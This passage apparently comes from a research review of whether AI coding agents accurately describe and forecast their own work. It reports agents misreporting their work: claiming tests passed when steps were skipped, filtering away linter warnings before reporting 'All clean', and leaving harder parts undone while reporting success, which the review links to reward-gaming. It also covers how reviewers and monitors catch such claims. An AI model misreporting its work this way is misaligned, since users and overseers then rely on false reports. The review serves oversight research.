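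The number of tokens depends partly on how an agent works. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. This habit differed between models, and among those that used more tokens, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. The models also ranked in much the same order by token use on problems that all of them solved as on problems that none of them solved. They therefore had stable tendencies that they could in principle have known about. If their forecasts left out the repeated file actions, that would explain why the forecasts were low.

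The models had modest success at forecasting their own costs, but this could reflect either self-knowledge or an ability to judge the size of the job. Bai and colleagues did not ask them to predict the cost for AI agents in general, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Chance also limits how accurate any forecast can be. When the same model tried the same problem four times, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

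The second study concerned success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three models and had a separate agent, running on the same model, estimate the chance of success. After reading the finished patch, the estimating agents were far too optimistic:

| Model | Average estimate after reading the patch | Actual success |
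|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini was no less optimistic before starting work, when its estimates averaged 99%. Early estimates seemed slightly better than late ones at telling successes from failures. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful task and one failed task, GPT-5.2-Codex's early estimates were higher for the successful task 62% of the time and its late estimates 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the agent more confident and draws its attention away from what makes the task hard.

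Estimates made during the work were not much more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell in both successful and failed attempts, and slightly more in the successful ones.

These forecasts concern results. An agent might know that it will run the tests without knowing whether its patch is right. The forecasts also don't isolate self-knowledge, because a reviewer who knew nothing about the model could answer whether the task would succeed or the patch was correct. They do show that optimism about AI work isn't limited to the harmful behaviours in the nine tests.

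### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other experiments have found that models have some access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses an influential study in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own next response, such as its second word. They also trained other models to predict these features from the same record of behaviour, but the models predicting themselves did better. Binder and colleagues took the difference as a sign that a model can use information about itself that other models cannot.

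A more recent benchmark, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), found an advantage without any such training. It tested about ten models on four tasks without letting them reason in writing first. Each model had to predict a particular word of its own answer, identify which of several similar prompts had led to a text it had written, give clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a word, and forecast how it would decide an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021).

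The dilemmas are the most relevant task here because the model had to forecast a decision it would reach only after much more work. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. This is not the definite proof that Naphade and colleagues take it to be that models have access to their own longer-term behaviour, because the prompt told the model it was going to reason step by step, which may simply have produced a more careful answer. Asking how a capable AI system would decide after careful reasoning might have worked just as well, but they didn't test this.

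Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. In the published example, the model reported the injection immediately, before writing anything from which it could have guessed the answer.

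Another of these experiments is closer to an agent's account of its own work. The researcher put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When the researcher also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It had apparently used its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge whether it had intended the word.

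Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, that models usually fail, and that the setting is unnatural. The experiment can confirm only that the model detected the injection and named the right concept, so other details in a correct report may be invented. Still, this is causal evidence that some of a model's statements about itself depend on what is happening inside it. The results on generic self-descriptions don't contradict this.

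### Why access to a state is not knowledge of a habit

These findings fit together if one distinguishes what a model is doing now from what it tends to do. When a model reads a question, it does much of the processing needed to answer it. That processing may already contain the second word of its reply or its leaning towards one option, and training can teach the model to report these.

A habit differs from a current intention because it spans many sessions. Suppose an agent tests its final version in 70% of jobs. When a manager asks how often it does so, nothing in the model's activity at that moment has to correspond to 70%, because the model cannot see those sessions, with their different files, errors and interruptions. It might correctly report that it now intends to test the invoices but be unable to tell her how often it carries out such intentions in a long job. To work out the rate,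 it would need to do the job many times or read a record of earlier jobs, which a new session usually lacks.

Blandfort and Pawar offer roughly this account as a hypothesis. Their best evidence comes from repeating the training that Binder and colleagues had used, which taught the models to predict a single reply but not much about how they tend to behave. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its own next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3 30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

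A smaller result supports the first half of the account. Models read the exact exam questions and predicted how accurately another, named model would answer them. The forecasts fitted the forecasting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading the questions seems to have triggered the forecasting model's own processing, which then influenced the forecast whichever model it was about. This would give a model an advantage in predicting itself on a question it can see, but little help with a long job that hasn't started.

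Nobody has yet confirmed the account by examining a model's internal activity. Blandfort and Pawar propose searching that activity for a signal that tracks the model's long-run rates of behaviour. If researchers found one, it would mean that models have the information but fail to put it into words, and training might help more than it has so far.

### Questionnaires, and the human comparison

Some researchers have tried to learn about models' tendencies by giving them personality questionnaires. These measure some traits that sound like working habits, such as conscientiousness and self-regulation (self-control and pursuing goals). *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' answers with their behaviour in psychological tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour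 were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The researchers also told models to be agreeable or self-controlled. One could easily tell which models had received the instruction from their questionnaire answers, but mostly not from their behaviour, though with at least one wording the models told to be agreeable did conform slightly more. Wang's poker players, told to play "tight-aggressive", showed a similar pattern.

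Han's finding is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it first appears. The test measures whether traits and behaviour go together as they do in people, but a model could describe itself accurately even if its traits went with different behaviour than they do in people. The individual results also compare answers from the same model under slightly different prompts and settings. Trained assistants answer questionnaires fairly consistently, so there was little variation to link with behaviour. One model, Qwen3 235B, matched the human pattern in 82% of cases, significantly more than chance. The older design also lacks the controls that make the newer study persuasive. Even so, a high conscientiousness score is a poor reason to expect an agent to finish its checks, because an instruction can raise the score without changing the behaviour much.

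People have a similar difficulty. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. When asked why they did something, people give a cause that seems plausible under general theories of why people act. In one experiment, passers-by compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason.

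Part of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence follows the same logic as asking about AI agents in general. They compared the explanations of participants in an experiment with the guesses of people who had only heard about it. The two were much alike, which suggests that the participants were drawing on the same common theories as everyone else.

The comparison has limits, because Nisbett and Wilson studied people's explanations of things they had already done, while Blandfort and Pawar studied forecasts of how often a model will do something. People can also learn about their habits by watching themselves or hearing from colleagues. A language model whose parameters stay fixed between sessions can do this only if a record of its past behaviour is in its context window. In the experiments, such a record raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but another model with the same record made better forecasts.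 A manager with logs of earlier jobs may therefore do better to study them, or have a second system study them, than to ask the agent what it usually does.

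## Why might an agent fail to notice a step it skipped?

The migration agent skipped the test of the invoices table in its second session. In the third, it reported that every table had passed its test, and nothing in its context window contradicted the report. An agent in that position can't use its usual habits to infer whether it ran the test, since models predict their own working habits poorly. It can notice the missing test only if it has some evidence that the test was skipped, so the first question is what evidence is available, and the second is how well models use it.

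### Four evidence positions

Suppose the manager asks whether anyone tested the invoices. She could put the question to four different readers:

| Who answers | What evidence they have | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A new session with no record | The files and both databases as they are now | Whether the invoices are correct today, but not whether an earlier session tested them |
| A new session with the agent's own summary | The same, plus whatever the agent wrote | A gap or contradiction in the summary, but not a plausible false claim |
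| The session that moved the invoices | Its full trajectory, unless the harness has trimmed it | That no test followed the move |
| A separate reviewer with the logs | The trajectories of all the sessions | That no session tested the invoices |

The session with no record can't tell that the test was skipped, but that hardly matters in this job because the session can run the test itself. This works only while the skipped step can still be done. If the manager's rules had also required a backup before the move, no later session could make that backup once the move was done.

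A summary can leave a new session worse off than no record at all. If the summary reads "tests pass", the agent has less reason to run them. If a more specific summary gives test results for the customers and the orders but none for the invoices, the next session can see what is missing.

A complete log shows which commands ran, but someone still has to judge whether they tested the right thing, as with the flush patch. It may also lack important output. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a linter but kept only output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked and noted that the linter had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The agent's filter may have removed the warning.

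### How a claim becomes a premise

Suppose the second session had ended with the note "Orders and invoices moved, tests pass", although the agent had tested only the orders. The third session reads the note, sees no reason to test anything again, and writes that all three tables are verified. When the manager asks a fourth session whether the firm can delete the old database, it finds the invoices marked as tested in both documents and answers yes, although the second document relied on the first and neither session had tested the invoices.

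In the third and fourth sessions, the agent drew reasonable conclusions from the information it had. Yang and colleagues point out that a false claim that gets through review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report without retracing the actions behind it. They found unfaithful claims in more than a third of the reports they sampled, but leave measuring how often such claims spread into later work to future studies.

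Accurate notes can also deteriorate when a model rewrites them, especially through repeated summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) graded notes fact by fact across chains of handoffs between agents. Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one, and it disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record. The experiment covered facts lost from notes, not false claims added to them. Still, an agent that wrote its summary from the second session's log could have noticed that the invoice test was missing.

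Another precaution is to keep the agent's account separate from what the software recorded. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted programming agents and had others take over the work. One of their handoff formats has separate sections for recorded facts, including the last test command and its result, and for the previous agent's notes. The recorded result in their sample is a failed test, so if the previous agent had written "tests pass" underneath, its successor would have seen the contradiction. In the migration, the recorded section would have shown that the last test covered the orders.

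### How much a report can reveal

Shin, whose agents claimed to have read files individually when they had not, argues that no reader could have discovered this from the agents' text. The argument uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *B* be what the agent did, *Y* the text it wrote, and *f*(*Y*) a verdict that a reader reaches from the text alone. Then:

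*I*(*B*; *f*(*Y*)) ≤ *I*(*B*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that no reader, however clever, can extract more information about the agent's behaviour than the text carries.

For example, suppose that agents follow a required procedure in 60% of sessions, and that they claim to have followed it in 95% of sessions whether they did or not. The manager reads a report that makes the claim. The probability that the agent complied is:

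(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.60

The claim has told her nothing. Now suppose that agents make the claim in 95% of the sessions where they complied and 70% of those where they didn't:

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70) ≈ 0.67

The claim is now weak evidence of compliance. A report without the claim would be more informative, because it would lower the probability of compliance to 20%, but only 15% of reports would lack it. On average, the presence or absence of the claim provides about 0.09 bits of information, out of the roughly 0.97 bits needed to know for certain whether the agent complied. Reading the claim more carefully cannot increase that amount.

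The inequality doesn't establish Shin's further conclusion that the gap between claims and behaviour is undetectable from text alone. It limits the reader to the information the text carries, which may be a lot. To reduce the limit to zero, Shin considers only the residual, *B* − E[*B* | *Y*], the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict, and assumes that this residual is statistically independent of the text.

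For a yes-or-no question such as whether the agent complied, that is a very strong assumption. In the second example, with compliance counted as 1 and non-compliance as 0, the prediction from the text is 0.67 when the agent makes the claim, so the residual is either 0.33 or −0.67. Without the claim, the prediction is 0.20 and the residual is either 0.80 or −0.20. The residual therefore depends on the text, and the assumption fails. It can hold only if the text carries no information about compliance or fully determines it. Shin acknowledges that in the latter case a reader can recover the behaviour from the text.

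If an agent has to write down a reason for every decision, writing the reason is the required step. A report that gives the invoice totals from both databases is better evidence that the agent did the check than "tests pass", because an agent that hadn't looked up the totals would probably get them wrong.

Shin's own results suggest that the agents' text carried some information. Six language models judged the same sessions as the human raters, also from the text alone, and chose the right one of three verdicts 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. These figures are preliminary. The majority of the human raters recognised none of the compliant sessions. The raters did worse than guessing, so they probably leaned towards the other verdicts, and their score is therefore not evidence that the text was uninformative.

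The inequality doesn't limit a reader who has the log, because that reader's verdict no longer depends on the text alone. Nor does it limit the agent while its tool calls are still in its context window. The inequality can explain why the agent in the third session of the migration would believe a false note, but not why an agent would overlook a test it skipped a few minutes earlier.

### Reviewing one's own work

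In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and assured the user that they would now exist. It reread its routine only after the user had restarted the server and got the same errors, although it could have done so at any time. It then found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

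Part of the reason may be that models judge their output more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for faulty programs and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. A model rated its patch in the same reply, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the researchers presented the same patch as if the user had supplied it.

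When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when it rated its patch in the next turn and 89% when it did so in the same reply. In both of those cases, the ratings rose mainly for patches that were wrong.

The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced. The layout of the conversation was not enough to cause it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as if Claude had written them, the figure stayed at 99%. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written some insecure code also had little effect, usually changing its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about the risks in its code didn't consistently reduce the bias.

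Khullar and colleagues tested short, simple exchanges, not long sessions or sessions that the harness had compacted. Their models also rated finished patches rather than looking for missing steps. An agent could plausibly be just as lenient about a gap in its own procedure, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected a planted error in text from the user but missed the same error in their own output. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some models to correct it, so those models could recognise the mistake.

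The direct evidence for starting a new session for every review is weaker than it first appeared, although these results seem to favour doing so. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and compared four kinds of review. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors the review found.

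| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished piece only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, finished piece and original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after the first | 21.7% |

A review in a new session, given only the finished piece, clearly beat a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), though the language of the reviews also differed between those two conditions. Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). All four scores are low, and the review in the new session found only about 27% of the planted errors.

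The first version of the paper reported that a new session beat all three alternatives. Song later withdrew part of that claim after finding a problem with one run of the single same-session review. The Claude Code session that managed the experiment had copied the reviews into result files without keeping the original output. For that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and without a log to check, Song couldn't confirm that they came from real reviews. With the run included, all three differences would have been statistically significant.

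### What a reviewer misses by looking only at the outcome

A reviewer who sees only finished work can find errors in it but usually can't tell how the agent produced it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much this matters using a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and Mohammadi then made 300 altered versions, each with a single fault. In one type of fault, the agent refunded a customer without checking that the order was eligible. If the order was eligible for a full refund, the customer still got the right amount and the same reply.

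A small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the cases from the customer's request and the agent's reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, and the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty cases of each type. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the correct versions of the same cases just as often. Mohammadi therefore used a paired score:

paired discrimination = share of faulty cases flagged − share of their correct versions flagged

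The score was zero for all four types. The judge was reacting to the kind of case and had no information about the fault. Similarly, the manager learns nothing from a claim that agents make equally often whether or not they complied.

Mohammadi also varied the judge's input and task. The table gives the paired scores for the faults that left the reply unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
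|---|---|---|
| The request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| The request, reply and every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

A better instruction helped the judge a good deal, but only when the judge could see the agent's steps. When told to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 correct cases. It missed most of the cases where the agent had looked up the order a second time and never read the refund policy when it saw the same steps but was told to judge only the reply.

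The step-checking judge rarely compared the reply with the evidence. In some cases, Mohammadi had added one of four invented sentences to an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim, unsupported by the log, to have cancelled a subscription. The judge always caught one of these sentences, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. A reviewer who checks the procedure can therefore miss a false report, so someone has to ask for the reply to be checked against the evidence as well.

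The step-checking judge also did less well on real mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 cases itself, an automatic check found 13 in which it had stopped too early. The judge flagged only six of them. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the case were resolved. The experiment used one simulated support desk and two small models, and the smaller model flagged nearly everything. The exact rates may therefore not apply to stronger reviewers, but no reviewer can find a fault that doesn't change the text it receives.

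### The same model with a better question

Yang and colleagues tested a much stronger reviewer, FaithDetector, on reports from real programming sessions. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives an agent's complete report and the trajectory that led up to it, but nothing the user or agent wrote afterwards. It is instructed to look for the researchers' four categories of unfaithful claims, and it returns a verdict on each claim with the relevant evidence and its reasons.

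The researchers compared it with simply asking the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" GPT-6 Astra had the same reports and trajectories in both conditions.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's lead was about 13 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.5). In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, while the simple request found no clear problem in that part of the report.

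GPT-6 Astra missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims when given only the simple request, even though it had the records that could expose them. The same model found many of the missed claims when given more detailed instructions, so the limiting factor for those claims seems to have been how the researchers set up the review.

It isn't clear which part of the set-up helped. FaithDetector had the categories, but it also had to check the report claim by claim and return its results in a fixed form, while the simple request let the model mention only the worst problems. Yang and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. They also scored both methods against their own annotations, which may share some of the detector's mistakes. They didn't test the detector without the trajectory log, so the experiment doesn't show how much the log contributed. Mohammadi's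 results suggest that detecting some faults would depend entirely on it.

Agents sometimes leave faults that they could fix if told only that something was wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents worked through chains of programming requests, and in one condition they received a "verification failed" message when a hidden check found a fault. Without the message, they repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, depending on the model. With it, they repaired between 28% and 60%. The message also led to an extra round of work, which may account for some of the improvement, and agents that received it broke more of what had previously worked.

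FaithDetector reviewed other agents' work, so its results don't show that those agents could have caught their own false claims. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the detector's instructions in the session where it wrote the report, then giving the same report, log and instructions to a new session of the same model. Any difference between the two sessions' results would show how much having done the work affects an agent's ability to notice what it left out.

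## Why does the gap arise, and what reduces it?

A reviewer such as FaithDetector can find a false claim in an agent's report, but only after the agent has skipped the step. To prevent further omissions, developers need to know why agents skip steps that they can describe well. During training, developers may never have compared the agent's description with its work, or they may have rewarded work that only looked finished. Old habits and a crowded context window may also lead the agent away from its plan during the session. These explanations call for different remedies, and some are better supported than others.

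### Training that never compares the two

Developers train a language model in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a test.

As Pres and colleagues point out in their position paper, all these methods score the answer to each prompt separately, so none of them compares a model's advice with its work.

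This could explain why an agent's advice in one session differs from its behaviour in another. It is a weaker explanation for why an agent abandons a plan it wrote ten minutes earlier, because the plan and the work belong to the same run. Training could score them together, depending on what the reward measures.

### A theorem about rewarding text

Shin tries to prove that a gap is inevitable when the reward measures only what an agent writes. Let *y* be the agent's message to the user, *b* what it does, *R* the training reward and *U* the value of the work to the user. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

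- A1: *U* depends only on *b*.
- A2: *R* depends only on *y*.
- A3: *b* can vary even when *y* stays the same.

Suppose an agent writes "I have read all fifty files individually" and receives a reward of 1 for this message. Under A2, it receives the same reward whether it opened every file or made a single batch call. Under A1, the two runs can differ greatly in value to the user. Training therefore does not favour the careful run, and an agent with the highest possible reward may still do the job badly.

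That much is right, but the three assumptions don't imply Shin's other conclusion, that agents will, on average, claim to comply more often than they do. For example, if messages earn the same reward with or without the claim, an agent could claim to comply in 50% of sessions and actually comply in 60%, with its behaviour varying both when it makes the claim and when it doesn't. All three assumptions would hold, but the compliance gap would be −10 percentage points.

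The last step of the proof avoids this problem by assuming that training rewards promises to follow a procedure, and that agents favour shortcuts because they take fewer actions. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are claims about how training works that the proof doesn't establish. Even with them, the theorem doesn't predict the size of the gap. It would hold for an agent that always promises to comply and complies 99% of the time, just as it holds for Claude Sonnet 4, which had a gap of 100 points.

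### What real rewards measure

A1 is stricter than necessary. Users also value a clear message, and Shin notes that the argument only requires behaviour to matter to some extent. A3 is easy to accept, but A2 is doubtful. It fits reinforcement learning from human feedback as developers have usually applied it to language models, with people comparing pieces of text, but Shin concedes that it fails if the reward also depends on the log of tool calls.

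It also fails if the reward depends on results. When Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma models on the button game, the reward came from the buttons the models pressed, regardless of what they had written. A programming agent can likewise learn from whether its code passes a test. Such a reward depends on the steps the agent takes, but only through their effect on the result.

Suppose the migration script works. A run that tests the invoices and a run that doesn't will both end with a correct database and earn the same reward. If the script often fails, runs that include a test will end with a correct database more often, and training will favour testing.

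A weaker version of A2 therefore still holds, because a reward based on results gives no credit for a step that leaves the result unchanged. We would expect agents to keep the steps that help them pass and drop the others. The agents in *VISTA* did roughly this, testing their code but skipping the page audits. Shin cites a similar result from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed that a worker with several tasks will concentrate on those whose output the employer can measure.

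The pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. A proper test would train the same model with and without a reward for procedure, which Shin didn't do. The closest experiment is a pilot of 24 sessions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which Shin fine-tuned on examples of agents following the user's method. Compliance in choosing the right tool rose to 67%, but the models never completed the whole job as instructed. Shin suggests that their earlier training on text limited them. Models of that size may also have trouble getting through fifty files.

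On this account, the remedy is to score the log as well as the message and the result. Careful and careless runs could then receive different scores in training. But an agent could exploit the log score by running tests that cannot fail.

### Rewarded for looking finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that training has favoured skipping steps, rather than merely ignoring whether agents do them. He calls the result *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects this tendency is a mix of habits that training rewarded and a good deal of motivated reasoning, rather than a plan to deceive anyone.

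His evidence comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult jobs. In one, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which lets one operation wait while others continue, and to make it possible to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes and included testing them. It then added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It did not add any of the interruptions or test anything.

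The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

In another case, a model ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, although the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

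The parts models skipped were typically the harder ones, where the models were more likely to fail and a program could not easily check the result. Greenblatt guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded models for leaving such parts out without saying so.

A small calculation shows how this could happen even if the grader never knowingly accepts incomplete work. Let *s* be the chance that an honest attempt at a hard part succeeds, and *d* the chance that the grader notices when the agent has left it out. Suppose that the agent loses the reward if its attempt fails or the grader notices an omission. Skipping then earns the reward more often whenever:

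1 − *d* > *s*

In a made-up example where attempts succeed 60% of the time and the grader notices 30% of omissions, an agent that tries earns the reward 60% of the time and one that skips earns it 70% of the time, so training will favour skipping. On an easy task with a good automatic test, attempts nearly always succeed and the test catches nearly every omission, so trying earns the reward much more often than skipping. The problem should therefore be worst on work that is both difficult and hard to check, which is where Greenblatt saw it.

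The obvious remedy is a grader that notices more omissions. One commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds that much work is hard to check only at first. A strategic memo that nobody can evaluate today may be easy to judge in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed, so developers could train models on users' later feedback.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year for work comparable to his. He is less hopeful about tasks on which human experts often disagree, because it is hard to build a better grader for them.

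### How far the grading explanation goes

All of this is based on one experienced user's impressions of two models that Anthropic has since replaced. His jobs were also unusual because he ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

One commenter in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes an experiment that tests the grading argument more directly. A model played a word game in which pairs of words had to appear in a common phrase, and a reward model scored its answers. The player learned to stress that its phrases were really common even when they weren't. So training with a grader that a model can fool can lead it to oversell, at least in a toy setting. We can only guess that Claude learned to oversell in the same way.

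A more basic objection is that some of these failures may not involve such a tendency. Dai, commenting on the post, distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries but makes "innocent" mistakes because it isn't good enough. An agent that can't tell that its plugin is broken will overstate its success even if it never learned to exaggerate. Better grading might not help such an agent much until it could judge its own work better.

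Greenblatt acknowledges that he often can't tell whether a model knew about an omission. The best sign that it did is that it admitted the omission as soon as he asked. But a direct question may also prompt a model to check something it hadn't considered while working. This may have happened when gpt-oss-20b walked into walls and then correctly answered questions about them.

Another commenter, who works at an AI company, accepts the observations but argues that current models don't scheme against their overseers and generally admit mistakes when asked directly. He thinks the post gives these points too little weight. Greenblatt agrees about the admissions. If they are right, the manager would have done better to ask the migration agent "Did you test the invoices after moving them?" than to rely on its report, provided the evidence was still in the session's context.

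### Habits and a crowded context

An agent may also depart from its plan for reasons unrelated to looking good. When Liu and colleagues told Devstral-small to write the patch before the test, it kept writing the test first, though this did little to make it look better. A model that has learned to repair programs in one order may continue in that order.

The plan is also only one part of the text in the context window, and its position can affect whether the model follows it. Shin cites research showing that models make better use of the beginning and end of a long text than of the middle. In 192 sessions, Shin gave agents the same instruction in different places. Compliance was 26% when the instruction appeared in a tool's description and 65% when it appeared in several places. Position accounted for 8.9% of the variation in compliance, much less than the 35.8% accounted for by how the request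 was framed.

Greenblatt noticed that models were more likely to stop before finishing a task when they were far into a long session. Opus 4.5 often did this near the end of its 200,000-token window. Opus 4.6, which had a million-token window, did it at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, before the window was full. He suggests that training may have penalised long runs, or that runs may have failed when they overran the window. In that case, the long context would trigger a learned habit of finishing rather than make the agent forget the plan.

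If agents stray from a plan because they lose track of it, repeating the plan should bring them back to it. The reminders in Liu and colleagues' experiment helped all four models solve more problems, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. Greenblatt wrote a skill that strongly told the model to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but the model often ignored it. Neither result suggests that forgetting is the main cause.

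He had more success with a separate planning agent that split the job into smaller tasks, reviewed each one and reassigned any missing work. Starting a new session for the remaining work also often helped. These results don't settle the cause, because a smaller task both shortens the context and leaves the agent less to skip.

### Training a model to match its own description

If the gap arises because training never compares what a model says with what it does, developers could add that comparison. Pres and colleagues make the general case for this in their position paper, arguing that more data is unlikely to be enough because developers have nearly exhausted the easily obtained text and models still contradict themselves. Consistency is also a practical training signal because the model supplies both answers, so software can often score whether they agree without knowing which is correct.

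One version of their proposal keeps the ordinary training objective and adds a second term:

total score = ordinary score + *λ* × consistency score

The number *λ* sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary score is still needed because a model that refused every request, and described itself as doing so, would be perfectly consistent but useless. Pres and colleagues also conjecture that a better-behaved model will be easier to describe and a well-described model easier to control. They cite one study in which consistency training made specially prepared models more sycophantic.

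#### The training loop

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a working method. Each round pairs a question about how the model handles a certain class of requests with a request from that class. The model answers each prompt several times, without seeing its answers to the other.

The software trains the explanations by scoring each one on how well it predicts the model's most likely behaviour. It trains the behaviour by scoring each response on how well it fits the most likely explanation. Training then makes the high-scoring explanations or responses more likely. Developers can train either the explanations or the behaviour alone, or both at once in any proportion.

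Suppose the migration agent says it tests every table, but it actually skips the last one most of the time. Explanation training would push it towards saying "I usually skip the last table", and behaviour training towards testing that table.

#### Coins and refusals

The first experiment used imaginary coins, because the right answer is easy to calculate. A model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, from 10% to 90%. The training material included sample flips for all 100 coins but gave the correct chance for only 50. Pres and colleagues then used explanation training on 40 of the other 50 and kept the remaining ten for testing.

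The score is the logarithm of the probability that a coin with the stated chance *p* would produce the model's own flips. For *h* heads and *t* tails:

score = *h* ln *p* + *t* ln(1 − *p*)

The model scores highest when the chance it states matches what it actually does. If it produces seven heads and three tails, stating a 0.7 chance of heads scores −6.11, while 0.5 scores −6.93 and 0.9 scores −7.65.

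In the constitutional experiment, the model wrote short rules about how it handled sensitive requests, such as those that invite hate speech. No formula can decide whether a reply follows a rule written in ordinary language, so the model also acted as a jury. Each juror judged from a different ethical outlook, which tests whether the rule is clear enough to constrain readers who disagree. In the table of main results, an *R*² of 1 means the stated chances match the flips exactly, and 0 means they do no better than giving the average for every coin.

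| What training changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chances for the ten held-out coins | Fit with the model's own flips (*R*²) | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Stated rules about refusing | Another model's success in predicting refusals from the rules | 36% | 92% |
| Replies to requests | Failures on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The model's score on the ten held-out coins rose from 0.24 to 0.64, which is encouraging. It did about as well as a model given the correct chances for all 90 other coins, which scored 0.62. With only ten coins, the difference between those two scores is too small to be meaningful. HarmBench failures fell without a substantial increase in refusals of harmless requests.

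The coin result is relevant to Blandfort and Pawar's account of why models predict their habits badly. The model learned to state a rate, the chance of heads, for coins that weren't in its explanation training. But unlike a working habit, a coin's chance of heads doesn't depend on what happens during a long job.

#### Accurate about bad conduct

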